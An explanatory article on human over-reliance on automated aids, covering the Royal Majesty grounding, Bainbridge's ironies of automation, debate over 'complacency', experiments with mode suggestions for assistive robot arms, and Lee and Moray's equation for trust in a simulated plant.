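# Over-reliance on automated suggestions in human-machine control

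## What control aids suggest and how reliance on them goes wrong

A control aid is an automated system that helps a person operate a machine by alerting them, proposing an action or carrying one out. Examples include autopilots, lane-keeping systems in cars and software that proposes a robot arm's next movement. When an aid is right nearly all the time, users tend to check it less. They may then miss its failures, follow its mistakes, or take over badly once it stops working. Engineers and psychologists call this over-reliance and have studied it since at least the early 1980s, first in process plants and aircraft cockpits.

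### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. The backup was a receiver for Loran-C, a radio system with transmitters on land. About half an hour after departure, the navigator compared the positions from the two receivers and found that they were within about a mile of each other.

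About 52 minutes out of port, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver dated from a time when satellite coverage was still incomplete, so it switched automatically to dead reckoning when it lost the satellites. Dead reckoning estimated the ship's position from the last known fix, the compass heading and the measured speed, without correcting for wind or current. The receiver signaled the change with one second of chirps that sounded like a wristwatch alarm, and it showed the letters DR and SOL on its small screen for the rest of the voyage. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

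Two further safeguards failed. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that flag, because the engineers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields. The autopilot also had a position-fix alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. Once the receiver was working from the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot, the two estimates agreed and the alarm did not sound. Meanwhile, an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship steadily off its track.

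The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the error and matched the map on the radar screen. On the evening of 10 June the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The echo probably came from another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he did not tell the master this. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. At 22:20 the ship veered and he switched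 to manual steering. Five minutes later it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The crew had other ways to find their position. The Loran-C receiver showed the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the receivers' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with where the ship must have been, and the investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, as it would be in harbour. At the usual 3 metres, it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning. The only radar in use was set to a range of 6 miles, and a 12-mile range would have shown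 Nantucket.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them to use it, flaws in its design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had.

### Modes, trust and two kinds of error

When the ship's GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, it changed mode. A mode is a setting that determines what an input does. For example, a joystick may move a robot's gripper in one mode and rotate it in another. The receiver kept the compass and speed readings in reserve while satellites were available, and based its position only on those readings afterwards. The coordinates on the screen looked the same in both modes.

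The chirp was an alert, a signal that something needs attention. A recommendation also specifies what to do about it. The *Royal Majesty*'s equipment sounded alerts, displayed positions and steered, but it did not recommend actions, so the accident is only a partial guide to aids that do.

Trust is the user's attitude that the aid will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is acting on the aid's output or leaving a task to it. The hourly GPS fixes on the chart are direct evidence of reliance. We can only infer the officers' trust, but the inference is fairly safe, since their testimony suggested that they thought GPS was better than the other instruments. The NTSB supposed that three and a half years of good service may have made a second source seem unnecessary. Calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the aid can do. The officers' trust was reasonably well calibrated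 while the antenna worked, because the receiver was then accurate to within 100 metres. It became poorly calibrated when the antenna cable separated, because the officers still believed what they had before.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated task less than is warranted, and so missing failures or noticing them late. The usual evidence is a missed sign like the letters DR, which went unread for more than a day. Automation bias means using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The second officer seems to have shown it when he preferred the map to his lookouts' reports. Two kinds of error can follow. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, as when the officers left the GPS position unverified while the position-fix alarm was silent. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation from the aid.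 The chief officer came closest to this on the *Royal Majesty* when he accepted the radar echo as the expected buoy because it coincided with the mark on the map.

The last five minutes also involved awareness of alternatives, which means knowing what other actions are available when a suggestion fails. In *On Your Watch*, which retells the accident from the crew's point of view, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) assume that the second officer blamed the steering when the ship veered. He took manual control, which did not help him find out where he was. The master had the same equipment within reach when he ran to the bridge, but he turned on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket.

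### Where a mode suggestion fits

In 2000 the automation researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that machines can take over into four kinds: sensing, analysing, choosing and acting. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver sensed the ship's position. The autopilot analysed by comparing positions, chose the correction needed to return the ship to its track, and acted by steering. Automation did a large share of all four kinds of work, which left the officers to supervise.

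A mode suggestion is a proposal by the aid to change mode, which the user may accept, ignore or replace. It belongs to the choosing stage. Sensing and analysing come first, because an aid that proposes rotating a gripper needs some estimate of where the gripper is and what the user wants to do with it. Suggestions should be much safer than an autopilot if the user actually reviews each change before it happens and still knows which other mode would work. If the user accepts every proposal by habit, the aid is in effect making the choice, even though the design leaves the final decision to the user.

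The degree of automation is how much of the four kinds of work the machine does. It affects how well people recover when the machine fails.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Twelve years before the grounding, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in general terms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with process industries and took some examples from cockpits. She argues that designers who think the operator unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not think how to automate. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

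Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is not working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Something close to this happened on the *Royal Majesty*. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that the letters DR stood between the two rows of figures that the officers were copying onto the chart.

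If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a human and takes more into account, the operator supervising it cannot check its decisions as they are made. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, even though the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

Taking over requires skill, and Bainbridge argued that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become inexperienced. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and it develops only through use and feedback. Operators also need a picture of what the process is currently doing, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before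 their shift to build it. An operator without that picture is out of the loop, no longer following the process closely enough to take over well. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge's last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

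She also argues in her paper that a person who follows a computer's advice will react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than one who can generate the sequence of actions alone, and will get no practice in generating it. Checking the advice also takes work. In a study that Arye Ephrath reported in 1980, overall performance was worse with computer aiding, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. Users may therefore save no work if they check every suggestion in full, but if they never check, they leave the machine in charge.

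Bainbridge reviewed other people's work and ran no experiment of her own. She gave no citation for the claim that manual skill decays. The studies she did cite compare experienced with inexperienced operators, so they show the value of skill but not how fast it erodes with disuse. She did not conclude that less automation is always better. One study in her review found that manual control was better for a single control loop, but an autopilot was better in a complex cockpit simulator. Later writers have mostly kept her diagnosis. About thirty years on, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

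### Does "complacency" explain anything?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that much of this vocabulary is empty. Their main example was automation-induced complacency. They objected that the term swaps one label for another instead of breaking a large idea down into measurable specifics, that no observation could prove it false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. Saying that the officers missed the letters DR because they were complacent is circular if the only sign of complacency is that they missed the letters. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers say less about inferred states of mind and more about characteristics of performance.

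Lützhöft and Dekker show what an explanation without the word might look like. In earlier months the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes. The map then jumped about on the radar screen and the position-fix alarm usually sounded, so the crew learned that a steady map meant good GPS data. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna, which largely stopped the jumping, and the officers had four months to get used to a steady map. Their rule was sensible, but it failed in a case none of them had met. The warning letters, about a sixth the size of the position figures, were on a receiver behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. Lützhöft and Dekker also ask why anyone installs a warning system if relying on it is a mistake.

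This explains the officers' reasoning better than "overreliance" alone. It is still a reconstruction, and parts of it are guesses, such as the claim that the noise of a busy departure drowned out the chirp. Lützhöft and Dekker are also somewhat unfair when they accuse the official investigators of falling back on the officers' motivation. The NTSB included training and design in its statement of probable cause and did not give "complacency" as its verdict.

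Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008 that experiments make concepts such as complacency and trust measurable. A researcher can set how reliable an aid is, plant failures in it, count how many of them people catch, and compare the result with the same task done by hand, as in the engine-monitoring experiments. The claim that people miss more failures with a reliable aid would be refuted if they caught just as many with it as without it.

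Dekker was not persuaded, and in *The danger of losing situation awareness* he criticized a 2010 model by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that links complacency to biased attention and to a loss of situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on). He repeated an older warning by John Flach that such models are circular. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which Dekker wrote with Hollnagel, takes up Bainbridge's theme and extends the criticism to the whole discipline. It argues that human factors treats variability in human performance as a liability, even though few of the discipline's own remedies would work without it.

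The two sides agree more than they appear to. Lützhöft and Dekker themselves write, citing Bainbridge, that operators monitor less effectively when automation has worked acceptably for a long time, which is the regularity the experimenters want to measure. The two sides disagree about whether naming this regularity explains a particular failure. The 2008 reply is less helpful on that question than it is in the laboratory, where an experiment has a comparison group and a count of failures caught. On the *Royal Majesty*, nobody recorded how often the officers looked at the receiver, or how closely the same men would have watched a less reliable one. Calling them complacent adds little to the facts that they plotted from the GPS and did not see the letters DR.

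## A robot arm that suggests when to change modes

Assistive robot arms let people with little use of their arms pick up a cup or open a door without a caregiver's help. The robot arm usually sits on a wheelchair or a table, and the user steers it with whatever device they can operate, often a joystick like the one that drives the wheelchair. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to spare users the work of changing modes. In one such experiment in 2023, participants said they had stopped thinking about the aid's suggestions for when to change modes.

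### Seven movements on two axes

A degree of freedom is one independent way a machine can move. The user of the Jaco, an arm made by Kinova, controls seven. The gripper can move left or right, forwards or backwards, and up or down. It can also turn about each of those three axes, and its fingers can open or close. A typical joystick tilts along only two axes, so it can drive two of the seven movements at a time, and the user presses a button to choose which two. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (2025), participants used a common division into four modes. One moves the gripper horizontally, one combines height with a rotation of the wrist, one covers the other two rotations, and one works the fingers. Kinova's own joystick also twists, which reduces the number of modes to three. Devices operated with the eyes, chin or tongue usually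 offer only two axes.

A user who wants to lower the gripper at an angle while turning it to match the handle of a cup has to break one smooth motion into pieces and change modes between them. Modes can also cause mode errors. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* defines a mode error as a correct command in the wrong mode, such as when the user pushes the joystick to lower the gripper and the wrist turns instead.

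Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used the Jaco arm at home every day. All three had trouble with the modes. Simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that they often gave up and let a caregiver do them, and they had to concentrate hard to remember which mode the arm was in. The researchers then timed six people without disabilities as they used a similar Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a jar. Changing modes took 17.4% of the time. Participants switched modes more than 100 times each on average, over about half an hour, and got no faster at it.

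### Switching at the best moment

Herlant and colleagues first tried to predict when people would switch. They assumed that people change mode when doing so gets them to the goal soonest. They tested this on a much simpler machine, a simulated robot that moved across a flat map, horizontally in one mode and vertically in the other. Fifteen people steered it to a goal, and the researchers used their average times to assign a number of seconds to each key press and each change of mode. They then used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the fastest route through a network, to find the faster mode at every point on the map. People were in that mode 93% of the time on an empty map, and 73% and 91% on two maps with obstacles.

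In the next experiment, with 13 participants, the computer changed the mode whenever the robot entered a region where the other mode was faster. In one version the user could change back and stay there, while in the other the computer reimposed its choice after every move. Participants preferred both versions to switching by hand, although neither made them faster. Herlant and colleagues found no difference in preference between the two versions, though they had expected the forced one to frustrate people. Some participants could not tell the versions apart. People rarely, if ever, resisted a mode change, and over time they seemed to adjust their paths to get more help.

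The researchers attributed this to trust, but they observed only reliance and did not measure trust. The reliance was sensible, because they had computed the map from a goal that the computer and the user shared, so the computer could not be wrong about where the user was heading. Someone who never needs to override an aid has no chance to learn how well the override works. Herlant and colleagues saw the danger in a related design, in which the user controls one mode and the robot controls all the others. If that robot made a mistake, the user would have to change modes by hand, correct the mistake and then return to the original task.

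### Suggestions from a camera

In a kitchen, the aid does not know the user's goal in advance, and each added degree of freedom greatly increases the number of positions to search. In *Learning to Map Degrees of Freedom for Assistive User Control*, Goldau and Frese (2021) replaced the map with a camera and a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. They also no longer assumed that each joystick axis must drive one of the arm's basic movements.

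Goldau and Frese represent a mode as a matrix *D* that converts the user's input *u* into the arm's motion *v*, using the equation *v* = *Du*. The input has one number for each of the joystick's *m* axes, and the motion has one for each of the arm's *n* degrees of freedom. In an ordinary mode, each column of *D* contains a single 1, so each joystick axis drives one movement. Their method lets an axis drive any mixture of movements, so a single push can move the gripper diagonally downwards while turning it.

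To choose the mixture, the network estimates a covariance matrix Σ from the camera image. This matrix describes how much each movement is likely to vary in this situation and which movements tend to occur together. If *V* is the motion that the user intends, the joystick can at best produce the closest motion that *D* allows. Goldau and Frese look for the *D* that minimizes the expected squared gap between the two, and they prove that it is enough to consider columns of length 1 at right angles to each other. The squared gap is then ‖*V*‖² − ‖*D*ᵀ*V*‖². Since *D* doesn't affect the first term, the task is to maximize the expected value of ‖*D*ᵀ*V*‖². By a standard result in linear algebra, the columns should be the eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues, which are the perpendicular directions along which the likely motions vary most.

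The first joystick axis therefore controls the most likely movement, and the second controls the most likely correction to it. When the user reaches for a bottle, the first axis might move the gripper towards it while the second sets how high up to grasp it. Once the gripper is close, one axis switches to grasping and the other to circling the bottle. The remaining eigenvectors make up further modes, which the user can step through to find a different movement. All the modes together still cover every motion of the arm. If the user does nothing, the arm does not move.

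Goldau and Frese tested this on a simulated two-dimensional robot with four degrees of freedom. Twenty-three people used it online, without supervision, to fetch boxes using four keys on a keyboard. They finished a run about 21 seconds sooner on average with the adaptive control than with the standard one, but they found the standard control easier. Some complained that the first and second directions occasionally swapped, so they could not learn which key did what. The speed gain is probably somewhat inflated, because both versions changed mode only after five seconds without input and the standard control depends more on changing modes. Several people found this delay too long with the standard control.

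The next step was a full arm in virtual reality. In *Adapt or Perish?*, Kronhardt, Rübner and colleagues (2022) had 39 people without disabilities steer a simulated Jaco with a two-axis control stick. They replaced the neural network with a script written by hand for this task, so that poor training would not affect the results. The adaptive control needed significantly fewer mode switches than the standard one, but it saved neither time nor effort. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) reports that participants in this study could not predict which combination would come next or how the arm would then move. With the fixed modes, one participant said, "it was best to intuitively remember where each function was". Bainbridge's point that checking a computer's advice takes work seems to apply here, since participants pressed the button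 less often but had to work out what each new combination would do.

### The 2023 experiment

Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues (2023, *In Time and Space*) tried to make the suggestions easier to read. They showed the suggested movement as a second arrow on the gripper, next to the arrow for the current movement, so that users could compare the two before switching. They also reduced the input to a single axis. Pushing the stick forward moved the gripper along the current arrow, and pulling it back reversed the movement.

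A script compared the gripper's position, rotation and fingers with the target and offered five movements, ranked by how useful they were likely to be:

1. The optimal suggestion combined moving, turning and working the fingers in one motion that brought the gripper to the object and grasped it, or released it at its destination.
2. An adjustment at right angles to the first suggestion, without the fingers, let the user shift the gripper while keeping it correctly turned.
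3. A pure translation moved the gripper towards the target without turning it.
4. A pure rotation turned the gripper towards the target without moving it.
5. The last suggestion opened or closed the fingers.

The user pressed a button to step through the list. Whenever the arm stood still, five small cubes above the gripper showed which of the five was active.

Participants worked under three conditions. In Classic, they received no suggestions and stepped through four fixed modes with a two-axis stick. In Continuous, the second arrow always showed the best movement at that moment, so users had to judge for themselves when to switch. In Threshold, the second arrow appeared only when the best movement differed enough from the current one. The controller then vibrated briefly and a tone sounded. The user could accept the new movement, carry on with the old one or step through the other four.

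Pascher and colleagues set the trigger for this prompt at 20%, on a scale from 0% for exact alignment to 100% for opposite directions. They based the scale on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between two motions, which is 1 when the motions point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. The paper gives no formula for the percentages in between. The simplest one that fits is (1 − cos θ)/2, in which case 20% would mean cos θ = 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. If the percentage instead grew evenly with the angle, 20% would mean 36 degrees. The angle may also be hard to picture in physical space, because the optimal motion includes rotation and finger movement. On either interpretation, the arm could be well off the best course before the user felt or heard anything, and users who waited for the prompt accepted that much deviation unchecked.

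Twenty-four people aged 19 to 37 took part, five of whom had controlled a robot arm before. None reported a motor impairment that might affect their reactions. The task in each trial was to pick up a blue block and place it on a red target. Everyone did eight practice trials and 24 measured trials in each condition, for a total of 1,728 measured trials. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions across participants. Workload is the score, from 1 to 100, on a standard questionnaire about effort and strain.

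| Average | Classic | Continuous | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per trial (seconds) | 30.96 | 16.61 | 16.54 |
| Mode switches per trial | 19.55 | 9.93 | 9.28 |
| Workload | 34.24 | 23.23 | 22.67 |

People took a little over half as long with suggestions as with Classic, made about half as many switches, and reported about a third less workload. All these differences were statistically significant. Pascher and colleagues had also expected Continuous to be faster than Threshold but more tiring, with more switches. They found no significant difference between the two on any of these measures.

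The time saved is too large to come only from fewer button presses. In the 2016 timings, changing modes took about a sixth of the total, so eliminating mode changes would have saved much less than the nearly half saved here. The arms and tasks were different, but most of the saving here probably came from the combined motions, which did in one push what took Classic users several. Some may also have come from the simpler input. Classic used two axes and the other conditions used one, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of good suggestions from the benefit of having only one direction to think about.

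The result may not generalize, because the script always had the exact positions of the block and the target, and there was only one of each. A system using a camera and a neural network would sometimes misjudge the scene or the user's intention. The figures therefore show the effect of suggestions that are nearly always right, which are also the ones people have the least reason to check.

### What the participants said

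The researchers interviewed participants after each condition, and two of them independently sorted the answers into themes. In the Threshold condition, many people had switched to the new movement as soon as they noticed the prompt. One said they had "trusted the system", another that they had relied on the suggestion, and a third that they had not had to think much. One participant described the whole procedure as pushing forward, pressing the button, pushing forward and pressing it again. That description was fairly accurate, since at the average speed Threshold users pressed the button about once every 1.8 seconds. They also had to move the arm in that time, which left little time to consider each suggestion.

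One participant tried Threshold with closed eyes and found that it "worked surprisingly well". This is very direct evidence of reliance, since the participant had given up the only means of checking where the arm was going. They could do this because the vibration and the tone signalled when to press the button. It would not have worked in Continuous, which used only the arrows.

It is less clear that the participant was complacent, because the script was so dependable that it needed very little monitoring. The block was also virtual, so dropping it did no harm. The participant may have trusted this aid about as much as it deserved. That level of trust would be dangerous if it carried over to an arm that used a real camera and held a cup of hot tea, but nobody in the experiment moved from a perfect aid to an imperfect one.

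The remark most relevant to over-reliance came from a participant who had felt too directed by Threshold. The researchers write that dependence on the prompts caused some people to "draw a blank when something went wrong because [they] forgot they had other options". The other four suggestions were still only one to four button presses away, and the cubes above the gripper showed them whenever the arm stopped. The whole Threshold condition took 32 trials including practice, or about nine minutes of control at the average speed, so if the participant really had forgotten the options, they forgot them quickly. They may also never have learned them properly, since the first suggestion was usually good enough and gave them no reason to try the rest. Bainbridge's account of fading skill fits the first explanation better.

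Pascher and colleagues do not report how many people had no idea what to do, and they quote only one of them. They also do not describe what had gone wrong. They had not planned any wrong suggestions, so the aid may not have been at fault. People in all three conditions found it hard to judge depth and to tell whether the gripper was in the right place, so a missed grasp is a plausible cause. Other participants recovered by stepping through the list until they found a movement that suited them, or by reversing the arm until a different suggestion came up.

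The researchers did not record where people looked or how long they took to recover after a problem. The average times suggest that people were rarely stuck for long, since Threshold was as fast as Continuous. But this analysis excluded three participants whose averages were extreme in at least one condition, and anyone who was badly stuck could be among them.

People seem to have looked at the suggestions more closely with Continuous, because nothing told them when to switch, and they were more often unsure how to approach the block. Some waited for a simple straight arrow and others went by feel. One participant called it "the golden middle" between the comfort of Threshold and the control of Classic. Participants also ranked it best of the three on average, although the differences in rank were not significant. If Continuous users did keep a better grasp of what the arm could do, they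 should have coped better with a bad suggestion. The experiment could not show this, because the two groups of trials differed only in how people completed a task that nearly always went well.

Several participants disliked the prompt itself. The person who had steered with closed eyes said five more minutes of it would have been too annoying. Another asked for several thresholds of varying intensity instead of a single one that "instantly beeps loudly at me". This is in effect a graded alert, whose levels show how likely or urgent a problem is.

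### Wheelchair users at a trade fair

The experiments on automatic switching and suggestions described so far did not recruit the people the arms are meant for. Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024) note in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* that nearly half of the user studies in the field include nobody with the disability in question. They also describe the background to the suggestion project. In early interviews and home visits, the intended users were wary of failures in fully autonomous robots and wanted to be in control at all times, which is a reason to expect them to behave differently from the participants in the experiments.

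For *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), Goldau, Pascher and colleagues took a real Jaco arm to a rehabilitation trade fair in Düsseldorf. Twenty-four wheelchair users, nearly all with limited or no use of their arms and hands, guided it to take objects from a shelf and put them in a basket. They controlled the arm with head movements, a joystick or large buttons. A program based on hand-written rules produced the suggestions, which appeared as arrows in smart glasses. The program had the starting positions of all four objects, but the user could choose any of them, so unlike the 2023 script, it could be wrong about what the user wanted.

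All the participants managed the task, and most liked the idea. But they were often unsure what the arm would do if they followed an arrow. Some felt that the right suggestion was missing and came to distrust the other suggestions. When that happened, the rest of the task became more complicated and the arm ended up in unexpected situations. Some also wanted manual control, which the study did not offer. People who already used a robot arm with an ordinary joystick had trouble adapting, partly because the arm no longer moved in the fixed directions they knew. Participants also rated how much automation they would like on a ten-point scale. They most often chose the middle, and nobody chose the highest levels.

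If anything, these people relied on the suggestions too little, whereas the 2023 participants may have relied on them too much. Disability is only one possible reason for the difference. After a training run, the wheelchair users did between one and four trials with their first device, in a noisy hall with an unfamiliar display. The students and others in the laboratory did 32 trials in each condition, with suggestions that were almost always right. People take time to get into the habit of accepting suggestions, and they are less likely to do so if the aid sometimes points to the wrong object.

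The study by Goldau and colleagues comes closer than its predecessor to showing how people recover from poor suggestions, because the poor suggestions really occurred. But it did not test recovery. The researchers planned no errors, did not compare the aid with fixed modes, and did not time what happened after a suggestion misled someone. Before analysing the times and switches, they removed trials with outside interruptions or major complications, leaving 69 of 81. This is reasonable for measuring normal use, but some of the removed trials may have been the most informative about failure.

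### A language model that switches by itself

In *LAMS*, Tao, Yang and colleagues (2025) returned to automatic switching, as in the 2016 experiment, but they used a real arm with seven degrees of freedom and had a language model, GPT-4o, choose the mode. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to what current models could do.

At the start of a task, and whenever the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, LAMS sends the model a text description of the arm's position and the objects' positions relative to it. The model assigns a movement to each of the joystick's four directions, and the program applies these assignments immediately. A screen shows the new assignments, with changes in blue. If the user disagrees, they can press a button to change what one direction does. A second language model turns these corrections into general rules, which LAMS adds to later requests. LAMS is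 more automated than Threshold because the user can object only after the change. A user who pauses to think may find that the joystick now does something else.

Ten people aged 21 to 25 used LAMS to pour from a bottle and to put a book on a shelf, three times each. The average number of corrections fell from 7.5 to 3.9 for the bottle and from 6.3 to 3.3 for the book. By the third attempt, people corrected LAMS significantly less often than they had to switch modes manually with fixed groups of movements, with switching rules written for each task, or with the same language model without learning. Most participants preferred LAMS, but a few liked the fixed groups better because they had memorised the best sequence of modes and wanted full control.

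Of the experiments on assistive arms described here, this one provides the most evidence about wrong choices by an aid, because the model made many and the researchers counted how often people corrected them. When the user needed to tilt the gripper up or down, LAMS had assigned the right movement 80% of the time, but only 50% of the time for rolling it and 40% for turning it left or right. People evidently noticed many errors and knew how to fix them. They made several corrections in every run, so they never went long enough without an error to forget how.

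Tao and colleagues' scoring method would miss the errors that over-reliance produces. They counted a rotation as correctly predicted if the joystick was set to that movement and the user carried it out, and as a mistake if the user switched to it by hand. If a user had accepted a poor choice and turned the gripper the wrong way, they would have counted this commission error as a correct prediction. They also left out completion times, on the grounds that these depended mainly on outside factors such as users' attention and familiarity with the task. That was defensible for their purpose, but a study of over-reliance would need to measure attention, along with the time between a wrong switch and its correction.

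### Better modes instead of suggestions

Redesigning the modes can also reduce mode switching, without any aid that guesses what the user wants. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Point and Go*. In their main mode, pushing the joystick forward moves the gripper horizontally in the direction it is pointing, tilting the stick sideways swings the wrist to point the gripper elsewhere, and twisting the stick raises or lowers the gripper. The same input always follows the same rule, so users can learn it once.

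Eleven people without disabilities used this system and ordinary modes to pick up a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. Point and Go cut the average time from 111.9 to 76.8 seconds and the number of mode switches from 11.1 to 7.4. Pauses, which may indicate that people are deciding what to do next, fell from 52.7 to 31.2. The relative savings are smaller than in the 2023 experiment, although the tasks and joysticks were too different for a close comparison. Point and Go doesn't use a camera or a script that needs the target's position, so it makes no suggestions that could be wrong.

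Wang and colleagues also tested a learned system that controlled all the arm's movements through two joystick axes. People picked up the banana about as fast with it as with Point and Go, but they took 183.5 seconds to open the cabinet, compared with 60.4 seconds. When they missed an important alignment while pouring cereal, they found it hard to correct. The system had no other modes, so remembering alternatives could not have helped. The researchers suspect that two axes did not give people full control.

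Point and Go makes some mistakes easy to undo. In its rotation mode, the gripper returns to its earlier angle as soon as the user lets go of the joystick. When participants rated how easily they could undo mistakes, Point and Go scored significantly better across all tasks than the learned system but not better than ordinary modes. The ratings cover mistakes people made while steering and don't measure how well they would notice and reject a bad suggestion from an aid.

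## How trust grew and fell in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Some users of the robot arms said they trusted the suggestions and others came to distrust them, but the researchers did not track how these attitudes changed from one trial to the next. John Lee and Neville Moray had tracked such changes in the early 1990s at the University of Illinois. They had people run a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, and asked them after every run how much they trusted the plant.

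### The plant and its faults

The plant had two pumps and a heater, and the operator could run each one automatically or manually. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version in which one pump moved the juice and the other moved the steam that heated it. The operator had to produce as much as possible without burning juice or having to recycle it. Changes took time to work through the system, as in a real plant.

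*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the schedule of the first experiment, in which participants did 10 training runs and 50 experimental runs over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on runs 26 and 40. A faulty pump did not deliver the rate it was set to. With a 30% fault, for example, a pump set to 14 would deliver about 10 or 18. Trust rose gently while the pumps worked and fell steeply after the faults.

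Lee (1992) reports in his dissertation on these experiments, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of both transient and continuous faults were spread over several runs. Trust therefore has some inertia, in that a rating depends on what has just happened and on how much the person trusted the plant before.

### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it with its coefficients in a US Air Force report. Multiplied out, and with the random term that the fitted model also contains, it is:

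*T*(*t*) = 0.570 *T*(*t*−1) − 0.740 *F*(*t*) + 0.296 *F*(*t*−1) + 0.062 *P*(*t*) − 0.013 *P*(*t*−1) + *a*(*t*)

*T*(*t*) is trust after run *t*, from 1 to 10, and *T*(*t*−1) is trust after the previous run. *F* is the size of the fault, which Lee and Moray coded as 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15, 20, 30 or 35%, with 0 for no fault. *P* is the plant's performance, from 0 to 100. The last term, *a*(*t*), stands for random influences that the other terms leave out. The previous run's fault has a plus sign because that fault has already lowered *T*(*t*−1), and the extra term restores part of that loss.

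Suppose the plant has been running at a performance of 70 without faults. If we ignore the random term, trust settles at 7.97. A 30% fault (code 3) then occurs for one run and lowers performance to 60. Trust after that run is 0.570 × 7.97 − 0.740 × 3 + 0.062 × 60 − 0.013 × 70, or 5.13. The fault then disappears and performance returns to 70.

| Run | Fault code | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
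| Before the fault | 0 | 70 | 7.97 |
| 1 | 3 | 60 | 5.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 70 | 7.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 70 | 7.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 70 | 7.78 |
| 5 | 0 | 70 | 7.86 |
| 6 | 0 | 70 | 7.91 |

Most of the lost trust comes back after a single good run. The rest returns slowly, because each further run closes only 43% of the remaining gap. A persistent fault lowers trust much more. If performance also stays at 60, trust falls from 5.13 to 4.53 on the next run and eventually levels off at about 3.7. If the operator then learns to work around the fault and brings performance back to 70, trust rises only to about 4.9.

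The equation includes just one previous run. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding the run before that did not improve the fit. Operators' trust could still reflect older events, since *T*(*t*−1) carries their effects forward, though more weakly over time.

The coefficients are not constants of human nature. With perfect performance and no faults, the equation gives a trust of 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) object that the model does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that it may apply only to this experiment. Raeth and Reising ran into this second problem when they adapted the model for fighter pilots. The plant's faults went no higher than 35%, so they had to choose a code for complete failure. They chose 5, although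 Lee had suggested that 5 would correspond to a fault of about 45%. With their code, an aid that failed completely would directly lower the pilot's trust by only 3.7 points at first, which seems far too little.

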